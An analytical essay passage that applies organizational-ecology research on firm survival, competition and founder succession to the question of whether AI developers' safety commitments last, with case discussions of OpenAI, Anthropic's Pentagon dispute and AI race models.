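These predictions are hard to test by counting which commitments survive, because old and young firms can lose them at the same rate for different reasons. In an invented example, a commitment in an old firm faces a yearly hazard of 0.01 that the firm dies and 0.25 that the firm withdraws or neglects the commitment. In a young firm, the hazards are 0.10 and 0.16. Both pairs total 0.26, so 27% of commitments survive five years in either kind of firm, but the firm's death accounts for 4% of the endings in old firms and 38% in young ones.

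Inflection, one of the three young firms among the seven original signatories, is the only signatory that has lost most of its staff. This fits the prediction, but a firm picked at random from the seven would be young 43% of the time. Inflection was also the smallest of the seven as well as the youngest, so its case can't separate the effect of age from that of size. The seven firms provide even less evidence about neglect of commitments, which outsiders can judge only by scoring each firm's conduct promise by promise.

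OpenAI is a difficult case for the view that founding commitments grow firmer with age. The company has reworded its eleven-year-old mission several times. In December 2026, a memo by co-founder Greg Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding goal ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. The memo does not amend the mission, and a company can pursue revenue to fund its mission. Still, the memo is not what we would expect if the mission were growing steadily firmer.

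Anthropic's record is closer to the prediction that older commitments last longer. Its November 2026 filing still gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, whereas it has revised its scaling policy, which is about two years younger than the company. But founders write the mission first and the detailed policies later, so the oldest commitments are usually also the ones that Hannan and Freeman ranked as hardest to change. Either a commitment's age or its place in the organization's core would therefore explain Anthropic's record. A recent commitment in the core would help to separate the two explanations, and OpenAI has one in its 2025 rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. If that rule outlasts the mission's current wording, a commitment's age probably matters less than its place in the organization.

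## Competition between firms

A firm's chances of survival also depend on how many rivals it has, how strong they are and which customers they don't serve. Organizational ecologists have a separate theory for each factor, but none was designed to address commitments.

### Acceptance, then crowding

The first organizations of a new kind have trouble getting anyone to take them seriously. Banks don't know how to judge a loan to one, and few people have the skills to work there. Each new founding makes the kind more familiar, which helps all of them. Once they are numerous, familiarity has little left to add, and they mostly take customers and staff from one another. Hannan proposed in 1986 that density, the number of organizations in a population, therefore has opposite effects early and late. Ecologists call this density dependence and usually write it as

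founding rate = F × exp(aN − bN²)

failure rate = M × exp(−cN + dN²)

where N is density and the other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from an industry's history. Foundings peak when N = a/(2b), and failures are rarest when N = c/(2d). The table uses invented constants (a = 0.04, b = 0.0002, c = 0.02, d = 0.0001) and gives each rate as a multiple of F or M.

| Density | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 |
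|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding rate | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Failure rate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Singh and Lumsden judged the evidence for the rise and fall in foundings to be strong, but the interpretation is more open to dispute. The sociologist Lynne Zucker objected in 1989 that ecologists never measured acceptance directly but inferred it from the number of organizations, which they also used to measure competition.

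Counting firms works best when they are of similar size, because six very large firms can crowd a market for chips and researchers as much as two hundred small ones. Taken literally, the formulas would put a dozen frontier AI developers at the far left of the curve, where each newcomer helps the others, but this may understate how much they compete.

The formulas may be more useful for thinking about the commitments themselves. When only one developer had a safety framework, no customer or regulator could call it strange that others lacked one. Once twelve companies had published frameworks, a developer without one could be expected to explain why. This acceptance should make firms less likely to withdraw their frameworks. Promises don't use up resources as firms do, but they can still crowd each other, because the twelfth company to publish a framework stands out much less than the first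 did. Crowding would most weaken the incentive to promise anything beyond the common standard. A basic framework could therefore last for years while firms drop the expensive clauses that once set them apart, because those clauses no longer bring a reward.

In 1989 Carroll and Hannan reported that organizations founded when their industry was crowded were still failing at higher rates long afterwards, perhaps because they began with too little money and had to settle for the worst customers. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer that starts today will be less able to afford expensive safety commitments throughout its life than one that started in 2015.

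### Rivals that make each other stronger

The American organizational scholar William Barnett argued that rivals become more dangerous with experience, whereas density gives every rival equal weight. A firm that loses customers looks for ways to improve, and if it finds some, its rivals have to improve in turn. Competition also removes the weakest firms, so those that remain are harder to beat. Barnett named this process after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

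A simplified version of Barnett's model is

hazard = h × exp(−bE + cR)

where E is the firm's own accumulated experience of competition, measured in years of rivalry survived, and R is the total experience of its rivals. Take six firms with ten units of experience each, and let b be 0.01 and c be 0.002. Each firm's experience lowers its hazard by a factor of exp(−0.1), and the 50 units held by its five rivals raise it by exp(0.1). The two cancel exactly. All six have improved and none is any safer, while a newcomer with no experience faces a hazard about 13% higher than if the six had learned nothing.

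Barnett tested the idea with Morten Hansen on Illinois banks, and later on computer manufacturers. Firms that had recently faced more competition were less likely to fail and were tougher rivals. Competition in the distant past had the opposite effect, which Barnett attributed to lessons that no longer applied.

A safety commitment is at risk under this kind of competition if it slows a firm's learning, because a firm that stops improving falls behind. What firms learn also depends on what customers can judge, which includes price and performance but seldom how thoroughly a firm tests for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. AI firms should therefore get steadily better at the kinds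 of safety that buyers can check, such as protecting buyers' data, but learn little from competition about other kinds.

### Room at the edge of the market

Competition can also create room for unusual firms. In 1985 work on American newspapers, Carroll argued that this happens in markets where large producers have much lower costs than small ones. Generalists, which try to serve nearly everyone, aim for the center of such a market, where most customers are. Singh and Lumsden explain that when there are many generalists, the center doesn't have room for them all, and those pushed outward use their size to beat the specialists there. After the weaker generalists fail, the few that survive spread over the center and leave the edges alone. Specialists then do better, even though the surviving generalists are larger than ever. Carroll called this resource partitioning.

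American beer is the best-known example. National brewers with huge plants drove out regional ones for decades after Prohibition, until fewer than a hundred breweries remained around 1980. By the late 1990s there were more than a thousand, nearly all of them tiny. Carroll and Anand Swaminathan (2000), in *Why the Microbrewery Movement?*, found that as the largest brewers' share of the market rose, entrepreneurs opened more microbreweries and brewpubs, and fewer of these failed.

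This left a puzzle, because the large brewers knew how to make the same kinds of beer and had a strong incentive to do it. Carroll and Swaminathan argued that many drinkers cared who had made the beer. These drinkers wanted it from a small brewer using traditional methods, and they rejected products that only imitated this. The national brewer Miller sold two of its beers under the name Plank Road Brewery and left its own name off the label. Companies that designed a craft-style beer but paid a larger plant to brew it had a similar problem. The microbreweries were protected by an identity that a mass producer couldn't credibly adopt.

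### Whether safety is a niche

A developer known for safety might seem to fill a niche in AI like the one microbreweries fill in brewing, and Anthropic comes closest to this. It makes safety part of its identity even when it addresses investors. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company presents its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety.

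But a microbrewery survives because it can stay small, which a frontier developer can't do. By Nolan's account, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. No company can recover that much from a few customers at the edge of the market. Anthropic sells to the same businesses and programmers as OpenAI and Google, so in Carroll's terms it is a generalist at the center of the market with the identity of a specialist. Under the theory, it has little protection there. If anything, the beer study suggests that growth puts the identity at risk, because customers who value a producer for being different will watch for signs that it no longer is.

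A safer firm has a real niche only if enough customers would stay with it when a rival's model was better or cheaper. Revenue totals don't show how many would. Large companies may also choose a developer because it seems dependable, a quality that overlaps with safety but is easier for rivals to match. The true specialists in AI safety are probably organizations that don't build frontier models, such as METR, which tests other developers' models. They can stay small, and their clients have an obvious reason to want a tester that doesn't compete with them.

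The labor market may offer safety commitments a better niche than the product market does. Researchers can see more of a firm's conduct than customers can, and some refuse to work for an employer they distrust. If a reputation for safety attracts scarce talent, it could pay for itself at the center of the market. A firm that abandoned the commitment would then lose staff even if no customer noticed.

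### How slowly selection works

Suppose that no such niche exists and that caution is simply a cost. Two types of firm start with half the market each. One type keeps a safety commitment that costs it 5% of its relative growth each year, so whenever the other type triples in size, the committed type grows 2.85-fold. After t years its share of the market is

share = 0.95^t / (1 + 0.95^t)

which is 47% after two years and 44% after five. It takes about 21 years to fall to a quarter of the market and 43 years to fall to a tenth. To reach a tenth within three years, the commitment would have to cost about 52% of relative growth every year.

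A given sacrifice can set a firm back further in a fast-growing market. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If a firm growing at that rate stopped growing for one month, it would end up about 12% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If a commitment caused one such delay every year, the careful type would hold about 41% of the market after three years. This decline is much faster than in the first example, but careful firms would still be common.

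Developers rewrote their safety policies within two or three years of first publishing them, and some named their competitors as a reason. Selection of this size had barely begun in that time. The firms also don't seem to have needed to lose ground first, since Anthropic revised its scaling policy while its sales were multiplying. Much of the erosion therefore probably came from firms adapting to competition that their executives expected. Some of it may have been unrelated to rivals, because a firm that writes the first policy of its kind is bound to find that parts of it don't work.

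A weakness of the calculation is that it treats selection as gradual. If investors decided to fund only the two leading developers, a small disadvantage could put a careful firm out of business in a single funding round. Executives who fear this may give up a safety commitment long before any firm has suffered in the market for keeping one. Their fear depends on what they believe about their rivals, and models of an AI race are meant to capture this.

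### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

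First suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/m, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. Against this, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made its own system more dangerous. The two effects balance when

s = m / (n × e)

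or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, m = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. All five would have done better by being careful together.

Fewer teams or less enmity reverses the result. With two teams the risk is 50%, and if enmity (e) also falls to 0.4, both teams choose full safety and the risk disappears. Risk also falls as m increases, because the race then depends more on skill and teams gain less by cutting corners on safety.

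Safety is lower when all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then chooses s = D/e, where D is its lead over the runner-up, because any more caution would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut corners and overtake. In the example with five teams, average safety falls from 0.20 to about 0.17. Publishing detailed comparisons of rival models could therefore increase the pressure on the leader when the race is close.

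A binding promise can easily be added to the article's model, which doesn't include one. With two teams, e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader irrevocably commits to full safety, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.9, so the risk falls to about 10%. The leader then loses the race, but its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.45 because the lower risk of disaster outweighs the loss of first place.

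The promise backfires if a third team is 0.1 behind the runner-up and has promised nothing. The runner-up and the third team then race each other, safety drops back to 0.2, and the leader's payoff falls to 0.10, half of what it would have been without the promise. Even with two teams, the promise has to be irrevocable, because once the runner-up has settled on 0.9, the leader could win by being slightly less careful than it promised. The model therefore gives little support to revocable pledges in a field with several close rivals, which is roughly what AI developers have made.

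The assumptions are severe, with one prize, one moment of choice, and no customers, courts or regulators. AI firms in 2026 sell many products to many buyers, and coming second can be extremely profitable, which should reduce the incentive to gamble. The Anh Han and colleagues have built evolutionary models in which developers copy whichever strategies are most successful. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), they let developers choose whether to pledge safe conduct, and had either peers or a government punish those who broke a pledge. The pledges worked because of this punishment, and could produce good outcomes without the innovation lost by punishing every risk-taker.

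### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Keeping a safety commitment also hurt Anthropic in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

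Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on February 24, 2026, and said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused the day before the deadline. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert national security systems.

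Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have split over them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The dissenting judge argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply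 chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that it would probably agree to do so.

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. By September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Lin had found that one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and that more than a hundred corporate customers had told Anthropic they worried about being associated with it. Anthropic puts the lost business at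 billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases however the litigation ended, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the ban, and $17 billion in the third. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but no published figure isolates the effect. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue when the dispute began and 0.15% a year later.

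The larger danger for Anthropic was losing every company that also worked for the military, but that danger shrank quickly. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on March 5 that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to a law firm's account of the case, Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic had risked billions when it refused, but the injunction and these concessions spared it the worst of the damage.

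Both selection and adaptation were at work. Selection occurred when the Pentagon replaced one supplier, which made its group of AI suppliers less restrictive. A single customer did this in a few months, far faster than the market-share example allows. Anthropic had already adapted before the break by offering to give up most of its restrictions on military use. It kept the two it described as essential to its founding purpose.

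Anthropic could afford to refuse because it was not a defense specialist. Ecological research reviewed by Singh and Lumsden suggests that specialists can survive short periods of bad conditions but do worse than generalists when conditions swing widely and stay bad for a long time. Conditions set by an administration can last four years. A developer that lived mainly on military contracts would have faced the same demand with most of its revenue at stake, and it would probably have had to choose between keeping the commitment and staying in business.

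## Founders' lasting influence and what happens when they leave

Anthropic's founders were still in charge when the company refused the Pentagon's terms, and nobody knows whether a hired successor would have done the same. Sociologists have studied how much of a founder's design lasts in other industries, and how organizations there fare after the founder leaves.

### How founders leave a mark

Imprinting is the lasting effect of founding conditions and founders' choices on an organization. The idea goes back to the 1965 essay in which Stinchcombe described the liability of newness. Founders decide whom to hire first, what to reward and who answers to whom. The first employees recruit people who fit in and build routines around those decisions, so later managers inherit staff and habits that suit the original plan. A choice that a founder made in an afternoon may be hard to undo ten years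 later, even if the reason for it has disappeared.

The most thorough test is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in 1994. It covered Silicon Valley technology firms with at least ten employees, most of them no more than ten years old. Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organizational blueprint in mind, and asked the current chief executive about the present. The researchers sorted the answers by what tied employees to the firm, how the firm chose them and what controlled their work. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) identifies five coherent blueprints among the 156 founders' answers.

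| Blueprint | Tie to the firm | Basis for hiring | Control of work | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 49 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Commitment | Belonging, or "love" | Fit with colleagues | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 |
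| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct supervision | 5 |

The other 70 founders described mixtures that matched none of the five. The engineering blueprint was the local default. Founders with a star blueprint hired brilliant people and left them alone, much as universities do. Those with a commitment blueprint wanted something like a family and often had Hewlett-Packard in mind. Autocratic founders offered a wage and expected obedience.

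*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) found that, among the project's first 100 firms, the founder's blueprint influenced which personnel policies a firm later adopted and how soon it hired a full-time personnel manager. Another analysis from the project found that the founder's blueprint predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had at the time of the interview, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. This is good evidence of imprinting, and it makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to match the present.

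But the blueprints themselves didn't last especially well. In about half the firms, the current chief executive described a different blueprint from the founder's, and the typical firm was only six years old. If the hazard of changing blueprint was constant, it was about 0.11 a year. That estimate may be too high, because two people can describe the same company differently, or too low, because the sample left out firms that changed blueprint and failed before the interviews. A founder's plan can therefore shape an organization for years after its leaders have stopped believing in it. An AI firm could similarly keep running its early staff's safety tests after its executives had lost interest in the reasons for them.

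### What happened to firms that changed the blueprint

Hannan, Baron and their co-authors followed 154 of the firms until June 2001. Twenty-eight failed, meaning they disbanded, vanished or were sold in what outside commentators called a defeat. A coefficient b in the analysis multiplies the hazard of failure by exp(b). The ranges in the table are calculated from the published coefficients and test statistics, and are relative to firms that made neither change.

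| Change | Firms in the sample | Coefficient | Hazard multiplied by | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New blueprint only | 33 | 1.18 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 9 |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | −0.12 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 5 |
| Both | 42 | 1.13 | 3.1 | 1.0 to 9 |

Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the hazard of failure, whether or not an outsider became chief executive. Bringing in an outsider without changing the blueprint had no clear effect. Hannan and colleagues conclude that employees and investors can accept a new leader more easily than a new idea of what kind of organization they belong to. The estimates support this conclusion, but only 18 firms had an outside chief executive and an unchanged blueprint, so the data can't rule out that outsiders also raised the hazard.

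No firm with a commitment founder failed, which is the study's most quoted result, but there were only about 11 such firms. If each had faced the sample's average failure risk of 18%, there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance of all 11 surviving. And four of them had dropped the commitment blueprint by the time of the interview.

Among the 42 firms that went public after the interviews, those that had changed their blueprint grew in market value about 5% a month more slowly than similar firms. The estimated gap was about 3% if an outsider had also taken over. The researchers suggest that employees may feel more betrayed when the leaders who made the original promises change the terms themselves. If so, a founder who rewrites a mission could damage trust more than a successor who does the same, although this sample is too small to confirm the difference between 5% and 3%.

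The main weakness is that nobody knew when each blueprint had changed. The failures all came after the interviews, so they can't have caused the changes, but a company already in trouble might have reorganized as a last resort and then failed anyway. The researchers looked for signs of earlier trouble and found that only industry, revenue and age predicted a change. Without dates, they also couldn't tell whether the added risk of failure went away once the disruption was over.

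### Why long-serving employees leave

A changed blueprint may do its damage by driving people away. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, had staff-turnover figures for 101 of the firms between 1991 and 1995. Before adjusting for other factors, their equation was

√turnover = 2.59 + 0.66 × (number of dimensions changed)

where turnover is the percentage of staff who leave in a year and the dimensions are ties, hiring and control. It predicts turnover of about 7% in a firm that kept the founder's whole blueprint and about 21% in one that changed all three dimensions. (The article gives a gap of only 3.9 points, which comes from squaring the increase instead of the whole sum.) The extra departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, and turnover hurt the firm's later performance. It is possible that some firms changed their blueprints because people were already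 leaving.

Turnover tended to be highest in firms that abandoned a star or commitment blueprint, or moved toward bureaucracy or autocracy, although some of these comparisons rest on one or two firms. Fast growth pushes AI developers toward bureaucracy too, and if they behave like the Stanford firms, they will lose some of the people who remember what their safety rules were for.

The project measured employment relations, not ethics, so a firm could have a commitment blueprint and no interest in whether its products were safe. To apply the results to a safety mission, we have to assume that employees see the mission as part of the deal they accepted when they joined, notice when it changes, and can easily leave. AI researchers can certainly leave, but it is less clear that most employees joined for the mission, especially in firms that have hired most of their staff in the past two years.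 Even with these assumptions, we could conclude only that dropping a mission is dangerous for the firm, and half the Stanford firms changed their blueprints despite the danger.

### Editors who believed in a cause

*Survival beyond succession* (Haveman and Khaire, 2004) deals more directly with moral purpose. It traces 2,593 American magazines from 1741 to 1860, of which 2,040 failed. Many founders wanted to save souls, free slaves or reform drinkers, while others just wanted to publish poetry or crop prices. Haveman and Khaire expected a founder's exit to do the most harm to magazines with a strong ideology, because a successor would rarely care as much about the cause.

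When a founding editor left, the magazine's failure rate rose by about 74% (95% range roughly 12% to 170%). The exit of a founding publisher, who handled money and printing, had a smaller estimated effect that could have been due to chance. A larger effect for editors is plausible because they decided what a magazine stood for and often wrote much of it. The novelist Charles Brockden Brown, for example, wrote nearly everything original in the *Literary Magazine and American Register*.

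Haveman and Khaire measured ideology by counting words expressing zeal in the opening statements of 120 magazines and gave each type of magazine a score from 1 to 3. They classed religious and social reform magazines as strongly ideological, and medical, scientific and literary ones as weakly ideological. They report that losing the founding editor did more harm to the strongly ideological magazines. But a label in their table of results gives 1 as strong and 3 as weak, which would reverse this finding.

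The label on the scores is probably wrong. Based on the number of magazines of each type, the average score per magazine would be 1.84 if 3 meant strong and 2.16 if 1 meant strong. Magazines with higher scores lived longer, so the average over all years of publication should be higher than the average per magazine. The published average over years is 2.06, which fits only if 3 meant strong. The direction of the finding therefore seems right, but its size is unusable because, with scores of 1 to 3, the coefficients imply that an editor's exit did more harm than average to every kind of magazine, which is impossible. The scores were also given to types of magazine rather than individual magazines, so a mild religious weekly counted as zealous.

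Magazines affiliated with a church, college or learned society had a failure rate about 37% lower than unaffiliated ones, though sponsors may have chosen magazines that were likely to last. The study offers little evidence that an outside sponsor can sustain a cause after its founder leaves. Affiliation did not clearly soften the effect of losing the editor, although there was weak evidence that it helped strongly ideological magazines.

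Scale limits the comparison with AI firms, since an early magazine might consist of one editor and a printer. A magazine that dropped its cause to stay in business after its founding editor left would also count as a survivor.

### Start-ups whose founders died

Founders often leave because the company is in trouble or investors want a new direction. Comparing firms with and without their founders therefore mixes the effect of the departure with its causes. Some recent studies avoid much of this problem by looking at founders who died young, since such deaths usually have little to do with the state of the business.

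NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* (2021) summarizes one such study, which found that the deaths of founders and other first-year staff had large and lasting negative effects on start-ups' survival, growth and productivity. Kim and Kim's *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (2024) found that start-ups became less willing to change after a founder left. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, a summary from one author's former university, the study covered 33,000 American start-ups between 1990 and 2015 and counted a change whenever a firm switched industry or moved. Losing a founder reduced the chance of such a change by about 24%. The effect was stronger in recessions and weaker if the founder had long experience in the same industry, perhaps because those founders had been attached to the old business.

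The proposed explanation is that founders are unusually able to bring together the resources that a big change requires. A mission is therefore not necessarily safe while its founder is in charge. Founders have the authority to rewrite it, and employees may accept a new version from them that they would reject from anyone else. OpenAI reworded its mission under a co-founder, and Anthropic's founders approved the revisions to its scaling policy.

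The Stanford data seem to contradict this. Among the firms that supplied turnover figures, 57% of those still led by a founder had kept the whole blueprint, compared with 23% of the others. But boards often replace founders because they want change, whereas a founder's death doesn't reflect a wish for change. The studies also measured different things, since a firm can move to another city without changing how it treats its staff. Whether a safety commitment survives may therefore depend less on the founder's absence than on why the founder left and who chose the successor.

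Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, again used founders' early deaths and found that losing a founder increased staff turnover. The effect was greater in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. Founders apparently don't become less important to their staff as the company grows, although one would expect them to if routines gradually took over from personalities.

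### OpenAI's five days without Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI nearly lost Sam Altman, a co-founder and its chief executive. Its nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to the mission rather than to investors. On November 17, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company the same day.

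Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

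Everyone claimed to be serving the mission. The directors had the best formal claim, because OpenAI's charter put humanity's interests first and its legal structure gave them the power to act on it. According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The employees considered this proof that the directors were unfit for their role. They believed the mission depended on the people doing the work, who wanted Altman back.

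However, it is doubtful that the staff carried on the founders' original intentions. OpenAI had more than doubled its staff since February, so at least half of those eligible to sign the letter had been there for nine months or less. They had joined the company that made ChatGPT, not the small research nonprofit of 2015. Many also had shares they hoped to sell soon. None of this shows that they were insincere. The directors had explained very little, so employees who trusted Altman had no evidence that might change their minds. Signing also carried little risk, since nearly everyone else was signing and Microsoft was promising jobs.

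The episode was a clearer test of the board's power than of the firm's safety commitments. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the removal had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. The old board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make the staff stay, and without them it would have controlled very little. When a firm's value lies mainly in staff who could leave together, its board probably needs the support of many of them to enforce a mission against a popular founder.

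Altman came back before anyone could see what a successor would have done with the mission, but the people who lost the dispute left. Two of the outside directors went immediately, and Sutskever left in May 2024 and started another company.

### Firms founded by former employees

A founder's influence can also spread when employees leave and start their own firms. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, studied this in 513 Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996. In 137 of them, at least one founder had recently worked at another local firm. Phillips called these firms progeny and argued that their founders brought clients, contacts and routines from the parent firm.

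During their first six years, the offspring failed at a rate about 38% lower than firms whose founders had no local experience. The founders' rank mattered, because senior people had more to take with them. Firms started by former name partners, the lawyers whose names appear in a firm's title, did better than those started by junior lawyers. They also resembled their parents more closely in their areas of practice and their ratio of junior lawyers to partners. The advantage of senior rank disappeared if the parent was large, perhaps because those partners brought habits unsuited to a small firm. Offspring of failed parents were also more likely to fail. Phillips concluded that founders may pass on routines whether or not they are useful.

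The parent firm's failure rate rose about fourfold when someone left to start a rival, and the effect halved roughly every seven years. The increase was larger the more the two firms competed. If the new firm covered at most a quarter of the parent's areas of practice, the parent's failure rate was about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, and if it covered more than half, about seven times. Phillips checked whether lawyers were leaving because their firms were already failing and found no evidence of this. But none of the firms had more than 500 lawyers, and Phillips expected the results for new firms to apply more widely than those for parent firms.

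Several AI developers descend from OpenAI in this way. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had been vice president of research. They left around the end of 2020 and founded a direct competitor in 2021. Musk, one of OpenAI's original co-chairs, left its board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

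OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after Anthropic's founders left, although the law firm results would have predicted serious trouble because the founders were senior and became close competitors. Departing lawyers may take their clients with them, but OpenAI kept its models, its computing contracts and Microsoft's money.

Anthropic fits the theory better as an offspring. Its founders brought OpenAI's method of training ever larger language models and the conviction that a developer worried about AI should build it. They changed the arrangements they thought inadequate. For instance, Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, while OpenAI became one much later. Phillips's data didn't include founders' reasons for leaving, but people who leave over a disagreement presumably copy what they took for granted and redesign what they fought about. Anthropic's safety commitments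 may therefore come as much from its founders' disagreements with OpenAI as from what they inherited there. The wide differences between xAI and Anthropic also suggest that a shared parent has little influence on how its offspring treat safety.

Safe Superintelligence went further than Anthropic. It promised to build only a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing in the meantime, so that commercial pressure couldn't distort the work. In November 2025, less than eighteen months after the founding, Sutskever said in an interview that he had come to attach more importance to releasing AI gradually. The founder himself was reconsidering the plan, which is a small example of what the studies of founders' deaths suggest about founders' ability to change a young firm's direction.

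Departures like these can preserve a commitment in the industry while weakening it in the parent firm. Suppose that 300 of a parent firm's 1,000 employees care strongly about safety, and that 100 of them leave to start a rival. The share at the parent falls from 30% to 22% and the new firm begins at 100%, though no one has changed their mind. Whether the industry becomes more careful then depends on which firm grows faster. If the parent stays ahead, the company most likely to make a dangerous release has lost the people most likely to object to it.

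### Founders who are still in charge

Most of the leading AI firms with a single dominant founder haven't yet had to manage without that founder. Altman still runs OpenAI, Amodei runs Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Liang Wenfeng runs DeepSeek. Musk controls the company that absorbed xAI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all survived the handover from their founders to hired chief executives, but they made their commitments on frontier AI afterwards, so they provide no evidence about whether a founder's safety mission survives the founder's departure.

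Inflection, which lost two of its founders to Microsoft, is one of the few cases of founder departure among smaller firms. Another is Safe Superintelligence, where Gross, the first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025 and his co-founder Sutskever took over.

OpenAI has also lost founders, though Altman remains in charge. By the end of 2024, eight of the eleven people it had named as co-founders in 2015 had left, including Sutskever and John Schulman. Schulman joined Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on making AI systems behave as people intend. In the magazine study, losing the person responsible for the content did clear harm, while losing the person responsible for the money did not. If that division applies to a laboratory, Sutskever was closer to an editor and Altman is closer to a publisher, so OpenAI has already been through the more dangerous kind of succession. It grew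 enormously afterwards, which suggests either that the comparison is poor or that the loss affected the company's purpose more than its chances of survival.

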